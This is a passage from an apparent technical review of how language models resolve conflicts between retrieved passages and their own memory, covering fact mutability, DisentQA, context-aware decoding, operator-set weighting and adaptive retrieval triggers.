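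Also, some of the facts labeled stable can change. About 27% of the stable set concerns a person's citizenship, political party or religion. As a check, Qwen-3-14B classified the stable questions, and it labeled 32% of them as being about something mutable. So a model that accepts a passage giving a politician a new party is not obviously failing to consider whether the fact can change.

The set of changed facts has a similar problem, since 441 of its 2,350 questions ask which award someone received. A new award doesn't cancel an old one, so an answer that names an earlier award is compatible with the new fact, but the model gets no credit for it.

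In a third combination, the passage was false and the fact had changed. Mutability can't help here, because it only suggests that the memory may be out of date. In one invented passage, Soto joins the Padres in a trade in early 2025. The Padres were a true answer in 2023, and only the date makes the passage false. For changed facts, GPT-OSS-120B gave the passage's answer 60.6% of the time when the passage was false and 63.7% when it was true. The small gap is unsurprising, because the model's training text ended in June 2024 and the true and false passages came from the same writer in the same style.

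### From noticing a conflict to acting on it

To use mutability, a model has to notice that its memory and the passage disagree, judge whether the fact can change, and accept or reject the passage accordingly. Wallat and colleagues had Qwen-3-14B check 1,000 pieces of written reasoning for each of these steps, from a small model and a large one, for each of the two combinations that test the cue. The table gives the percentage that showed each step:

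| Step | Qwen-3-8B, stable fact, false passage | GPT-OSS-120B, stable fact, false passage | Qwen-3-8B, changed fact, true passage | GPT-OSS-120B, changed fact, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the conflict | 16.8 | 42.3 | 10.2 | 19.6 |
| Judges mutability | 16.9 | 79.0 | 29.4 | 90.9 |
| Acts on that judgement | 3.1 | 3.5 | 25.3 | 62.9 |

The small model, Qwen-3-8B, mostly failed to notice conflicts. Each model had known the right answer to half of the stable questions in the sample, so Qwen-3-8B should have noticed a conflict in at least half of those cases, but it did so in only about a sixth. Wallat and colleagues describe noticing conflicts as largely solved for the large model, GPT-OSS-120B. That seems generous, but its rate of 42.3% is not far below the half for which it had a correct memory. The low figures for changed facts are harder to interpret, because a model that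 recalls nothing about a person's new job has no conflict to notice.

For stable facts, the large model's reasoning considered mutability in 79.0% of cases but used it to accept or reject the passage in only 3.5%. The model still gave the correct answer to about a third of all stable questions with a false passage, so it must have been rejecting passages for other reasons, perhaps because it remembered the fact well. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, as Wallat and colleagues acknowledge.

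*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which reviews experiments from 2024 on earlier models, suggests that a fact's mutability, or tendency to change over time, was the most consistent sign that a passage would fail to change a model's answer. It was a better predictor than the subject's popularity. Mutable facts would be the ones for which a model most needs to accept new information.

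### Stating the date and asking about mutability

Wallat and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. One added a line with today's date and the model's knowledge cutoff. The other kept that line and also told the model to consider whether the answer would change over time and to use that in accepting or rejecting the passage. The table gives the results for all six reasoning models (%):

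| Model | Changed fact, true passage: correct answer (plain / dates / dates and mutability) | Stable fact, false passage: false answer (plain / dates / dates and mutability) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0 / 72.7 / 72.9 | 76.4 / 79.5 / 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2 / 82.2 / 79.5 | 94.0 / 93.3 / 91.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5 / 81.8 / 78.5 | 91.3 / 90.7 / 90.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5 / 86.4 / 87.1 | 87.2 / 85.0 / 86.2 |
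| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 / 63.8 / 71.6 | 58.6 / 59.1 / 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 / 70.6 / 74.5 | 57.8 / 57.0 / 57.5 |

Stating the dates raised five of the six models' scores on changed facts by 3 to 12 points. The instruction about mutability raised scores further for the two GPT-OSS models, did little for Phi and Qwen, and lowered the scores of the other two. Neither prompt made much difference on stable facts, though GPT-OSS-20B gave slightly more false answers with both.

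The gains on changed facts came with more false answers when passages about the same facts were false. With the dates, GPT-OSS-120B's rate of false answers rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, and with the mutability instruction it rose to 74.1%. With that instruction, the model followed true passages 74.5% of the time, so the gap between true and false passages shrank from about 3 points to less than half a point. The prompt made the model more likely to accept any passage about a mutable fact. That is useful if the retrieved documents are reliable, but it gives no protection against a false report of a transfer or an election.

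The instruction did change what the models wrote. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on changed facts that used mutability rose from 20.0% with the plain prompt to 60.6% with the instruction. This is close to the 62.9% in the table of steps, so that table's reasoning probably came from the same prompt. For stable facts, the share never rose above 3%.

A separate test varied the passage's date. For true passages about changed facts, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning used mutability in 28.1% of cases when the prompt gave no passage date, 35.6% when it gave 2023 and 20.2% when it gave 2025. The 2025 date is after the model's cutoff, so it ought to be the strongest reason to think the model's memory is out of date. Perhaps the model more often accepted a 2025 passage without explaining why, but the test measured only its reasoning, not its answers.

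These experiments used one short passage per question, always written by a language model. Real search results differ in length, style and source, and often disagree with each other. The eight models in the full study were all open-weight, and most were small.

### Newer models and what the prompt asks for

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested more recent commercial models on 450 questions, mostly about the directors, authors and genres of creative works. Each question came after one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the false sentence, the models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct memory to override.

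When the models answered first and then saw the false sentence as a new source, the rate at which they followed it fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, but only to 96.0% for Gemini. Claude and GPT-5.5 kept their own answer more often when the subject was well known. Claude switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known. Longpre and colleagues instead varied how well known the substitute was.

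The instruction mattered far more than either of these. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document, or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With the first instruction, all the models gave the false answer every time. With the second, GPT-5.5 gave it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

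The commercial models could therefore distinguish between the two sources, and in the plain condition they probably took the sentence as something the user wanted them to accept, which is a reasonable reading of a prompt that states a fact and then asks about it. For a time-dependent question, though, neither "use only the document" nor "use your own knowledge" is a safe instruction, because either the document or the model's knowledge may be out of date.

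*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on facts they knew. The researchers used 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they generated a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests, these newer models still mostly chose the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their memory more often than the others.

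Luo and colleagues also found that only about a third of responses across the multiple-choice tests told the user about the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. When the models had to carry out a task with the document, such as drafting a leaflet, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A true report that someone has changed jobs is highly plausible, so a model that behaves this way would probably give the new employer without mentioning that it remembered another. A user asking about an earlier year would then have no hint that a second answer exists.

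### Real documents

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then gave the model the real passage containing the right answer. They used six question sets, including Natural Questions, and discarded cases in which the remembered answer didn't conflict with the passage. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral repeated their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Llama and Mixtral gave the correct answer about 77% of the time, and most of their remaining answers were new mistakes.

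GPT-OSS-120B did worse in the experiment by Wallat and colleagues. When its remembered answer about a changed fact was wrong, it repeated that answer 14.1% of the time despite being given a true passage. The prompts may account for much of the difference between the studies. In one prompt they print, Kortukov and colleagues instruct the model to extract the answer directly from the passage, while Wallat and colleagues warned models against doing that by default.

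The few failures were more likely when the model's wrong remembered answer also appeared in the passage, by 4 to 11 percentage points for Llama 2 7B. This matters for facts that have changed. Even adding the remembered answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text", raised the failure rate on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 12.5%.

One of the study's examples is the question "Who was the main performer at this year's halftime show?" The passage names Coldplay for the 2016 Super Bowl and mentions that Beyoncé had headlined an earlier one. The model answered "Beyoncé", which the study counts as wrong, but it is the right answer for 2013. The answer depends on the date, and the question gives only "this year". Reports of a transfer or an election often also name the previous team or office holder, so a passage announcing a change is especially likely to contain the outdated answer.

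## Giving the memory's answer and the passage's answer separately

If a model gives only one answer when its memory and a passage disagree, the user doesn't see the other. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give both answers and label each with its source, which they call disentangling the two kinds of knowledge. The model writes both answers on one line, as "contextual: ..., parametric: ...", where "contextual" means from the passage and "parametric" means from memory. One of their reasons for separating the answers was that some facts change, such as who is president of the United States.

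### Four versions of one question

The training data came from Natural Questions, using only questions that had a short answer and a passage in which annotators had found it. Neeman and colleagues turned each question into as many as four examples, which differ only in the passage. For "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?" the four are:

| Passage | Text the model sees | "Contextual" target | "Parametric" target |
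|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ukraine's seven neighbours, including Romania and Belarus | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered | The same text with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Nothing | unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | Text about the life of Rama, from a Hindu epic | unanswerable | Ukraine |

A model trained only on original passages could copy one answer into both places and always be right. Copying fails on the altered passage, made by Longpre and colleagues' substitution method, because the model has to take "Brazil" from the text and "Ukraine" from somewhere else. The empty passage leaves memory as the only source, and the random one trains the model to check whether the text answers the question.

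The "parametric" target is always the original Natural Questions answer. Neeman and colleagues assumed that the model had learned at least some of these answers from its general training text, and did not first test what it recalled.

The training set had 85,540 examples for each of three passage types (original, empty and random), but only 30,653 with altered passages, because the substitution works only when the answer is a named entity. The test set had 1,365 questions, each in all four versions. The main model was T5 with 11 billion parameters.

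### How well the two answers separated

To see which training examples mattered, Neeman and colleagues also trained models on only some of the four kinds, and trained others to give only one answer. The table shows the percentage of passage answers that were correct. For an altered passage, the correct answer is the substitute. The last column shows how often the two answers were identical.

| Training passages | Answers given | Correct, original passage | Correct, altered passage | Identical answers, altered passage |
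|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | One | 79.3 | 66.8 | n/a |
| All four kinds | One | 78.3 | 85.0 | n/a |
| All four kinds | Two | 78.1 | 84.9 | 18.5 |
| No empty or random | Two | 80.4 | 76.9 | 92.5 |
| No altered | Two | 80.2 | 64.6 | 99.7 |

Training on all four kinds of examples raised accuracy on altered passages from 66.8% to 84.9%. The improvement came from the examples rather than from giving two answers, since a one-answer model trained on the same examples did equally well. The model therefore gained the ability to give a second answer with almost no loss of accuracy.

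Accuracy on original passages fell by about one point. Neeman and colleagues read the 73 cases that the standard model got right and theirs got wrong. In 14, the answer was correct but worded differently from the reference, and in another 6 the question had several correct answers. In 8, their model output "unanswerable" when the passage contained the answer.

The last column shows why all the kinds of example are needed. When the researchers left out either the altered passages or the empty and random ones, the model gave the same answer from memory and from the passage in 92% to 99.7% of the altered cases. With every kind included, the two answers still matched in 18.5% of those cases.

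The full model did better on altered passages than on original ones. Neeman and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise altered text by its somewhat unnatural wording. If so, the result may not hold for real documents, which would lack that cue.

### How much of the memory answer comes from memory

If the "parametric" answer really came from memory, it would not depend on the passage. The full model's memory answers, scored against the original label, show that it does (% correct):

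| Passage shown | All test questions | Questions whose answer never appeared in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| Altered | 44.7 | 12.7 |
| Random | 30.2 | 7.1 |
| Empty | 31.1 | 7.4 |
| None (separate closed-book T5) | 27.7 | 9.8 |

The model scores high with original passages because copying the passage's answer gives the right result. Its 44.7% with altered passages is more surprising, because they no longer contain the right answer, yet the model did better with them than with no text. Neeman and colleagues think the model may pick up hints from the rest of the passage. The passage about Brazil, for instance, still lists Ukraine's neighbours.

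More worryingly, the memory answer was right in only 12.7% of the altered cases when the correct answer had not appeared in the question-answering training set (last column). With an empty passage, the model did slightly worse than the closed-book model. The percentages are consistent with a set of 338 questions, so the gap is only about eight answers. Neeman and colleagues report a strong tendency to repeat answers from the question-answering training. The "parametric" answer comes largely from Natural Questions and only partly from what T5 had learned from general text.

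The model also sometimes gave one answer where the other belonged. When an altered passage named Freddie Highmore as the first person on the moon, the model correctly gave "Freddie Highmore" as the passage's answer and "Neil Armstrong" as its own. But when another passage replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis, it gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" for both. When an altered table listed Ben Savage as the star of *Pirates of the Caribbean*, it gave the answer from memory, "Johnny Depp", for both.

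A smaller T5, with 770 million parameters, gave identical answers in 34.0% of altered cases, nearly twice as often as the large one. All these models are old and small by current standards, and newer ones would probably have more to recall.

### The two running examples

No later study appears to have tested DisentQA on time- or place-dependent questions. What follows is therefore an inference from its design and results.

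Suppose a DisentQA model has learned that Soto plays for the Padres, and it receives a 2026 passage that puts him on the Mets. At best it outputs "contextual: New York Mets, parametric: San Diego Padres". This is better than "San Diego Padres" alone because it shows the user that the answers disagree. But neither answer has a date, so the user can't tell which is newer. The output also has the same form when the passage is false, as in "contextual: Brazil, parametric: Ukraine".

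The model might not reveal the disagreement at all. In training, the two target answers differed only when researchers had falsified the passage, and with original passages the full model gave identical answers 93.6% of the time. A genuine report that Soto has joined the Mets is unaltered and would read naturally. If the model partly relies on odd wording to decide when its answers should differ, it may well give "New York Mets" for both. That is correct for today, but the second answer would be wrongly labeled as the model's memory, and a user who meant the 2023 season would get no hint of the Padres.

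Its memory target also depends on when the question was labelled. A question about Soto's team labelled in late 2018 would have had the answer "Washington Nationals". All four training examples would then teach the model to give the Nationals as its memory answer, even if its pretraining data included years of later coverage of the Padres. The same would happen with any question whose answer had changed since it was labelled. New labels would help only until the answers changed again.

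DisentQA also gives only one answer from memory. Hossain and colleagues found that a model can store both an old and a new fact and give the old one by default. A DisentQA model that had learned of both the Padres and the Yankees would report only one of them, so the reader would not see the conflict within its memory.

For the question about states, a model given a page on Nigeria would answer "contextual: 1 October 1996, parametric: 1959". Both dates are correct. Someone in Lagos needs the first and someone in Ohio needs the second, but the labels give only the source of each answer, not the country it applies to.

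The problem is worse if the search returns a page about Alaska and Hawaii. The model then writes 1959 twice, once from memory and once from the passage, and a user in Lagos sees two matching answers that are wrong for Nigeria. Matching answers are weak evidence when both depend on the same assumption about the country.

DisentQA was also trained as if retrieval were perfect. The original passage was always one that annotators had marked as containing the answer, and the unhelpful passages were either empty or about something else. A real search might return a passage that looks relevant but lacks the answer, such as a profile of Soto that never names his current team. Neeman and colleagues acknowledge that such passages would be harder.

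### Whether models report both answers without this training

Large models might not need special training to give two answers, since a prompt can ask for them. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed that a model facing a conflict should detect it, locate the conflicting information and give distinct answers. The models it tested detected conflicts well but had trouble with the other two tasks.

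Newer models still don't do this reliably without being asked. Luo and colleagues found that models mentioned a conflict in about a third of their multiple-choice responses. In all five models, responses that mentioned the conflict were more likely to keep the remembered answer. This was correct in their tests because every conflicting document was false. If the same pattern held for facts that have changed, models would mostly mention the conflict when rejecting the newer answer. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives a model), so they did not measure how much instructions could improve this.

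### Weighting the sources to get one answer

Most other methods produce one answer and change how much each source counts towards it. Several do this while the model is writing and need no training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced the simplest of these, context-aware decoding (CAD), in *Trusting Your Evidence*. In their example, a LLaMA model reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022 but still answers that it has won twice.

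CAD runs the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without. Let $p_{\text{pas}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{mem}}(y)$ be the probabilities of token $y$ in the two runs. The method then chooses tokens using

$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{pas}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{pas}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The fraction is large for tokens that the passage made more likely, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the fraction affects the score. Suppose a model gives the Padres a probability of 0.8 and the Mets 0.1 without the passage, and 0.5 and 0.4 with it. Ordinary decoding would still answer "Padres". With $\alpha = 1$, the score is $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ for the Mets and $0.5 \times 0.625 \approx 0.31$ for the Padres, so CAD answers "Mets".

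On Natural Questions passages with substituted answers, CAD raised the share of responses that gave the substitute from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA 30B. It also raised that model's accuracy on unaltered passages from 23.8% to 34.0%. For FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been trained on Natural Questions, it lowered accuracy on unaltered passages from 85.5% to 82.5%.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, tried to avoid such losses by intervening only where there is a conflict. Their method, COIECD, uses entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. The method compares how surprising each candidate token is with the passage, $-\log p_{\text{pas}}(y)$, with the entropy of the model's predictions without it.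 If the difference falls outside a normal band, the token counts as a sign of conflict. The new probabilities are

$$q(y) \propto \begin{cases} p_{\text{mem}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\, p_{\text{pas}}(y)^{\alpha} & \text{inside the band,} \\ p_{\text{pas}}(y)^{1+\alpha}\, p_{\text{mem}}(y)^{-\alpha} & \text{outside it.} \end{cases}$$

The second line is CAD. Yuan and colleagues describe the first line as leaning more on memory, but they set $\alpha$ to 1, which reduces it to $p_{\text{pas}}(y)$, the ordinary probability with the passage. So COIECD applies CAD to the suspicious tokens and ordinary decoding to the rest. On Natural Questions, FLAN-T5 3B scored 46.0% with ordinary decoding, 38.9% with CAD and 48.8% with COIECD. For Llama 2 13B, the three scores were within a point of each other.

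### The objection that these methods decide whom to trust in advance

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, object that CAD, COIECD and two similar methods all presume that the passage is trustworthy. They show that all four fit one formula:

$$q_\tau(y) \propto p_{\text{mem}}(y)^{1-\tau}\, p_{\text{pas}}(y)^{\tau}.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the model answers from memory, and at $\tau = 1$ it answers normally with the passage. When $\tau$ is above 1, the exponent on memory is negative, so the method penalises answers from the model's memory. CAD corresponds to $\tau = 1 + \alpha$.

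They then sorted test questions by what each model knew. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the results were (% exact match):

| Method | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| CAD | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| COIECD | 65.8 | 0.5 | 56.8 |
| AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

The middle column supports the objection less than it first appears to, because ordinary decoding was already at 1.0%. The model followed false passages almost every time even without CAD. CAD's poor performance when the passage was right is more surprising. This is partly because strong contrast made this model stop early and write "Greenland" for "Greenland shark", which exact match counts as wrong.

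Jiang and colleagues' own method compares the model's highest token probability with and without the passage. If the probability is higher with the passage, the method moves the model towards the passage, and otherwise back towards memory. Across four models, it answered 15.8% to 33.3% of the questions in the middle column correctly. For Soto, though, a model may be less sure of its answer after reading a passage about the Mets than it was of the Padres without the passage, and the method then moves it back to the older answer.

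AdaCAD, in the table above, sets $\alpha$ separately for each token, and pushes harder towards the passage the further apart the two sets of probabilities are. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tested whether that distance indicates which source is right. When the supplied information was wrong, the average weight was 0.375 if Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 if it could not. These are practically the same, so the distance detects a conflict but does not show which source is right.

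They also counted wrong answers in the 267 cases where the information was wrong and Llama knew the answer. With a plain prompt, 19.9% of its answers were wrong, because it often declined to answer. The figure was 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD. But AdaCAD was the best method they tested when the information was right.

### Letting the operator set the balance

Some later methods leave the choice of source to whoever runs the system. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, provide a single setting, also called $\alpha$, for tokens where adding the passage makes the model less certain. For those tokens the score is

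$$\alpha \log p_{\text{mem}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_{\text{pas}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the model answers from memory. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the memory terms cancel and the ranking is the same as in normal decoding with the passage. At $\alpha = 0$, only the passage's contribution is left. With Llama 3 8B and altered Natural Questions passages, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increased the memorization ratio from 9.9% to 71.9%, compared with 43.5% without the method.

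*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found that, in each of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models it examined, one direction in a single layer's activations encodes whether the model follows the passage or its memory. Researchers can adjust this direction to switch the model between the two. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also aims to control which source a model follows, favouring memory when the passage may mislead and the passage when memory may be outdated.

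These controls work, but someone has to know whether to favor the memory or the passage, and an automatic rule can choose wrongly. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate how well the model can answer a question by itself, and give the model that estimate along with two others about the passage. When the estimate was above 0.7, the model switched from its own answer to the passage's only 4% of the time, compared with about 42% when it was below 0.3. They suggest trusting memory above 0.7. That would be a mistake for Soto, because a model trained on hundreds of articles about him as a Padre would probably get a high estimate.

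Pham Van and Tran give a general reason why no fixed rule is enough. If $\pi$ is the share of questions for which the retrieved information is right, a fixed method's average score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S(1) + (1-\pi)\, S(0).$$

A method's average score changes linearly with how often the information is right, from its score when the information is always wrong to its score when it is always right. A method that scores best at one end therefore loses to another method at the other end, unless it is best everywhere.

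### Keeping both answers and then choosing

Pham Van and Tran criticise DisentQA for giving two answers without relating them or choosing between them. Their own system first has the model list what it knows about the question six times. A small trained network then assigns each note a confidence based on the notes' consistency and other clues. The model reports what the retrieved information gives, what it remembers, and whether the two agree, complement each other or conflict. The reply has the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." A final component can choose one answer or abstain, using a value of $\pi$ that the operator supplies.

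Eliciting memory in a separate step raised accuracy substantially. Among questions it knew, Qwen3.5 35B answered only 8.2% correctly when it read wrong information and answered in a single step, compared with 67.0% with the notes. DisentQA's leaks suggest the same problem, since its model writes the memory answer after reading the passage.

The full system also scored higher overall than the best alternative on a test where the information was fully right in one case in four. Its score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 45.3, against 29.4. It did worse than a plain prompt on questions about housing law, which the model mostly couldn't answer from memory, scoring 2.0 against 11.4. The main tests used facts from Wikidata instead of ordinary passages.

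The system has a label for complementary answers, which suits 1959 and 1996. But its prompt then asks for the single factually correct answer, and its theory of conflicts assumes that at most one source is right. In the Soto example, a model that has firmly memorized the Padres as the answer would probably list them in all six rounds, so the notes would look reliable however old they were. One value of $\pi$ also would not suit both a 2026 article about Soto and a match report from 2023.

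## Deciding when to retrieve

The methods in the previous section all start with a passage already in the prompt. In adaptive retrieval, the system first decides whether to search. Searching takes time and costs money, and an irrelevant passage can make the model get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. But a system that skips the search for the Soto question will answer "San Diego Padres".

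### Popularity thresholds

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, proposed searching only when the question is about something obscure. They built PopQA, about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata facts, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Models remembered facts about popular subjects much better. GPT-3 (davinci-003) answered 35% of all the questions from memory but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones.

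Giving GPT-3 one retrieved paragraph corrected a wrong answer for 17% of the questions and made a right answer wrong for 10%. When a right answer became wrong, the paragraph contained the correct answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall. For example, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black* without retrieval, but when given a paragraph about a director called Noel Black, it answered "Noel Black".

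Their rule has a separate threshold for each type of relationship, such as "director of" or "capital of". For a subject $s$ and relationship type $r$, the system searches if

$$\text{popularity}(s) < \tau_r.$$

They set each $\tau_r$ to the value that gave the highest accuracy on 75% of PopQA, then tested the thresholds on the other 25% and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The best system scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they stored so few of the facts that they needed retrieval for almost every question.

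PopQA can't show how the rule handles changing facts, because most of its facts don't change. Ten of its 16 relationship types are fixed or nearly so: place of birth, father, mother, director, producer, screenwriter, composer, author, genre and colour. A person's occupation or religion can change, but the sport someone plays, the country a place is in and the two types about capitals rarely do. None of the types covers office holders, employers or sports teams.

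Soto is famous, so a popularity rule would probably skip the search. A transfer also sends readers to a player's Wikipedia page, so Soto's popularity would rise just as the model's memory went out of date. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of popularity depends on time.

Setting a separate threshold for each type of question could partly fix this. If the tuning questions included many about players' teams, with current answers, the model would often be wrong from memory even about stars, and the threshold for that type would rise until the system searched nearly every time. But if the answers dated from 2023, the same tuning would lead the system to answer "the Padres" from memory.

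The question about states doesn't name a subject, so the system has nothing to look up. If it assumes the United States, the subject is one of the most popular there is, so the system answers "1959" without searching.

### Triggers based on the model's uncertainty

Other methods try to detect whether the model knows the answer. FLARE searches whenever the model generates a token with probability below a threshold, then has the model rewrite that part. DRAGIN works similarly but ignores common words and writes a better search query. Self-RAG trains the model to output special tokens that trigger a search and rate the results. Adaptive-RAG uses a small classifier to predict how complex the question is and choose no search, one search or several.

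Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight were full systems such as FLARE and Adaptive-RAG. The other 27 were standard estimates of a model's uncertainty, such as the average entropy of the tokens in its closed-book answer, combined with a classifier that decided whether to search. The table gives the share of responses that contained the reference answer (%) for some of them:

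| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Model calls per question (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| Always search | 49.6 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 3.1 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 2.0 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 4.5 |
| Best uncertainty estimate | 51.2 | 66.2 | 38.4 | 1.8 |

On questions that need one fact, the simple estimates matched or beat most of the complex systems with much less computation. One complex system, a version of Rowen, called the model more than 50 times per question. On questions that combine several facts, the best estimate was 7 points behind DRAGIN on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2 to 4 points behind the leading system on the other two datasets, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues are generous in calling the simple estimates comparable. The last row also reports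 the best estimate for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its scores.

Confident but outdated answers score well on these tests because the reference answers and the Wikipedia copy are both old. If a model is sure that the next Winter Olympics host is Beijing, which is the answer in Natural Questions, and the system skips the search, that counts as a good decision.

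### Results from 2026

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, argue that researchers usually compare adaptive retrieval with too weak an alternative, a system that reads five or more passages for every question. They compared adaptive retrieval with the best policy that ignores the question, such as always reading one passage or reading one for a random half of the questions. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B across seven combinations of model, dataset and document collection.

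When the system could read only half a passage per question on average, choosing by the model's confidence beat the simple policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With a budget of one passage or more, it was substantially better only in some of the tests on a large Wikipedia index, where reading the passages often changed correct answers to wrong ones. The largest gain there was 5.1 points.

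Dong and colleagues also prove how much any such method could gain when the budget is unlimited. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of questions that passages turn from wrong to right, and $\rho^-$ the share they turn from right to wrong. Even a perfect choice between searching and not searching beats the better of "always search" and "never search" by exactly

$$\min(\rho^+, \rho^-).$$

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with the Wikipedia index, the two shares were 14.7% and 13.2%, so the most any method could gain was 13.2 points. For facts that changed after training, the result favours searching every time, because the model's memory is almost always wrong about them and retrieved passages can rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. For these questions, the system needs to detect that the fact may have changed, which the model's confidence is not designed to do.

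Measuring confidence also takes time, since the model has to answer once without passages. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, that took 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 to 146 for searching and answering with one passage. The check was faster than always reading one passage only if the system then skipped the search for at least 73% to 96% of questions, depending on the setting.

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested three more recent models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, in July 2026. Each model gave a provisional answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and the system searched if the rating was below a threshold. Across 3,000 questions, this method had an average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always searching and 0.401 for never searching. It read 20.4% fewer passages than always searching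 but used 28.2% more tokens because of the provisional answer step.

The models were far too confident. Their average confidence ratings were 0.85 for GPT-5.5, 0.88 for Gemini and 0.66 for Claude, but only 36%, 38% and 23% of their answers exactly matched the reference. Exact match is strict, so this comparison exaggerates the overconfidence, though probably not enough to explain the whole gap. The best threshold for GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 1.0, so the system searched unless the model gave the maximum rating. With that threshold, GPT-5.5 searched on 98.5% of the questions.

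Always searching did significantly better for only one combination of model and dataset, Gemini on Natural Questions (0.415 against 0.368). This may be because Gemini's memory is newer than the reference answers. The retrieved passages came from the dataset's own material, so searching may have led Gemini back to old answers that matched the references. Sah and colleagues didn't test this.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to rate its confidence more accurately. If the model states a confidence of $p$, its reward is $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is $c$, the expected reward is

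$$c(2p - p^2) - (1-c)p^2 = 2cp - p^2,$$

which is highest when $p = c$, so the model does best by stating its true chance. Training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed.

They also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact, with a small classifier to decide whether each marker should start a search. This raised the share of wrong answers that led to a search from 15.1% to 88.2%. But both kinds of training reward answers that match the dataset's references, so if a reference dates from 2018, the model learns to be confident in the 2018 answer.

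### Why confidence is a poor guide for these questions

All these triggers assume that a model gives consistent answers when it knows something and varied ones when it doesn't. For questions that depend on time or place, neither assumption is safe:

| What the model has learned | Example | Its answers when asked repeatedly | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, still true | Soto's birthplace | The same | Nothing |
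| One answer, now outdated | "Padres" | The same | A newer document |
| One answer, for the wrong place | "1959", for a user in Lagos | The same | The user's location |
| Several answers, each true somewhere | 1959 and 1996 | Varied | The user's location |
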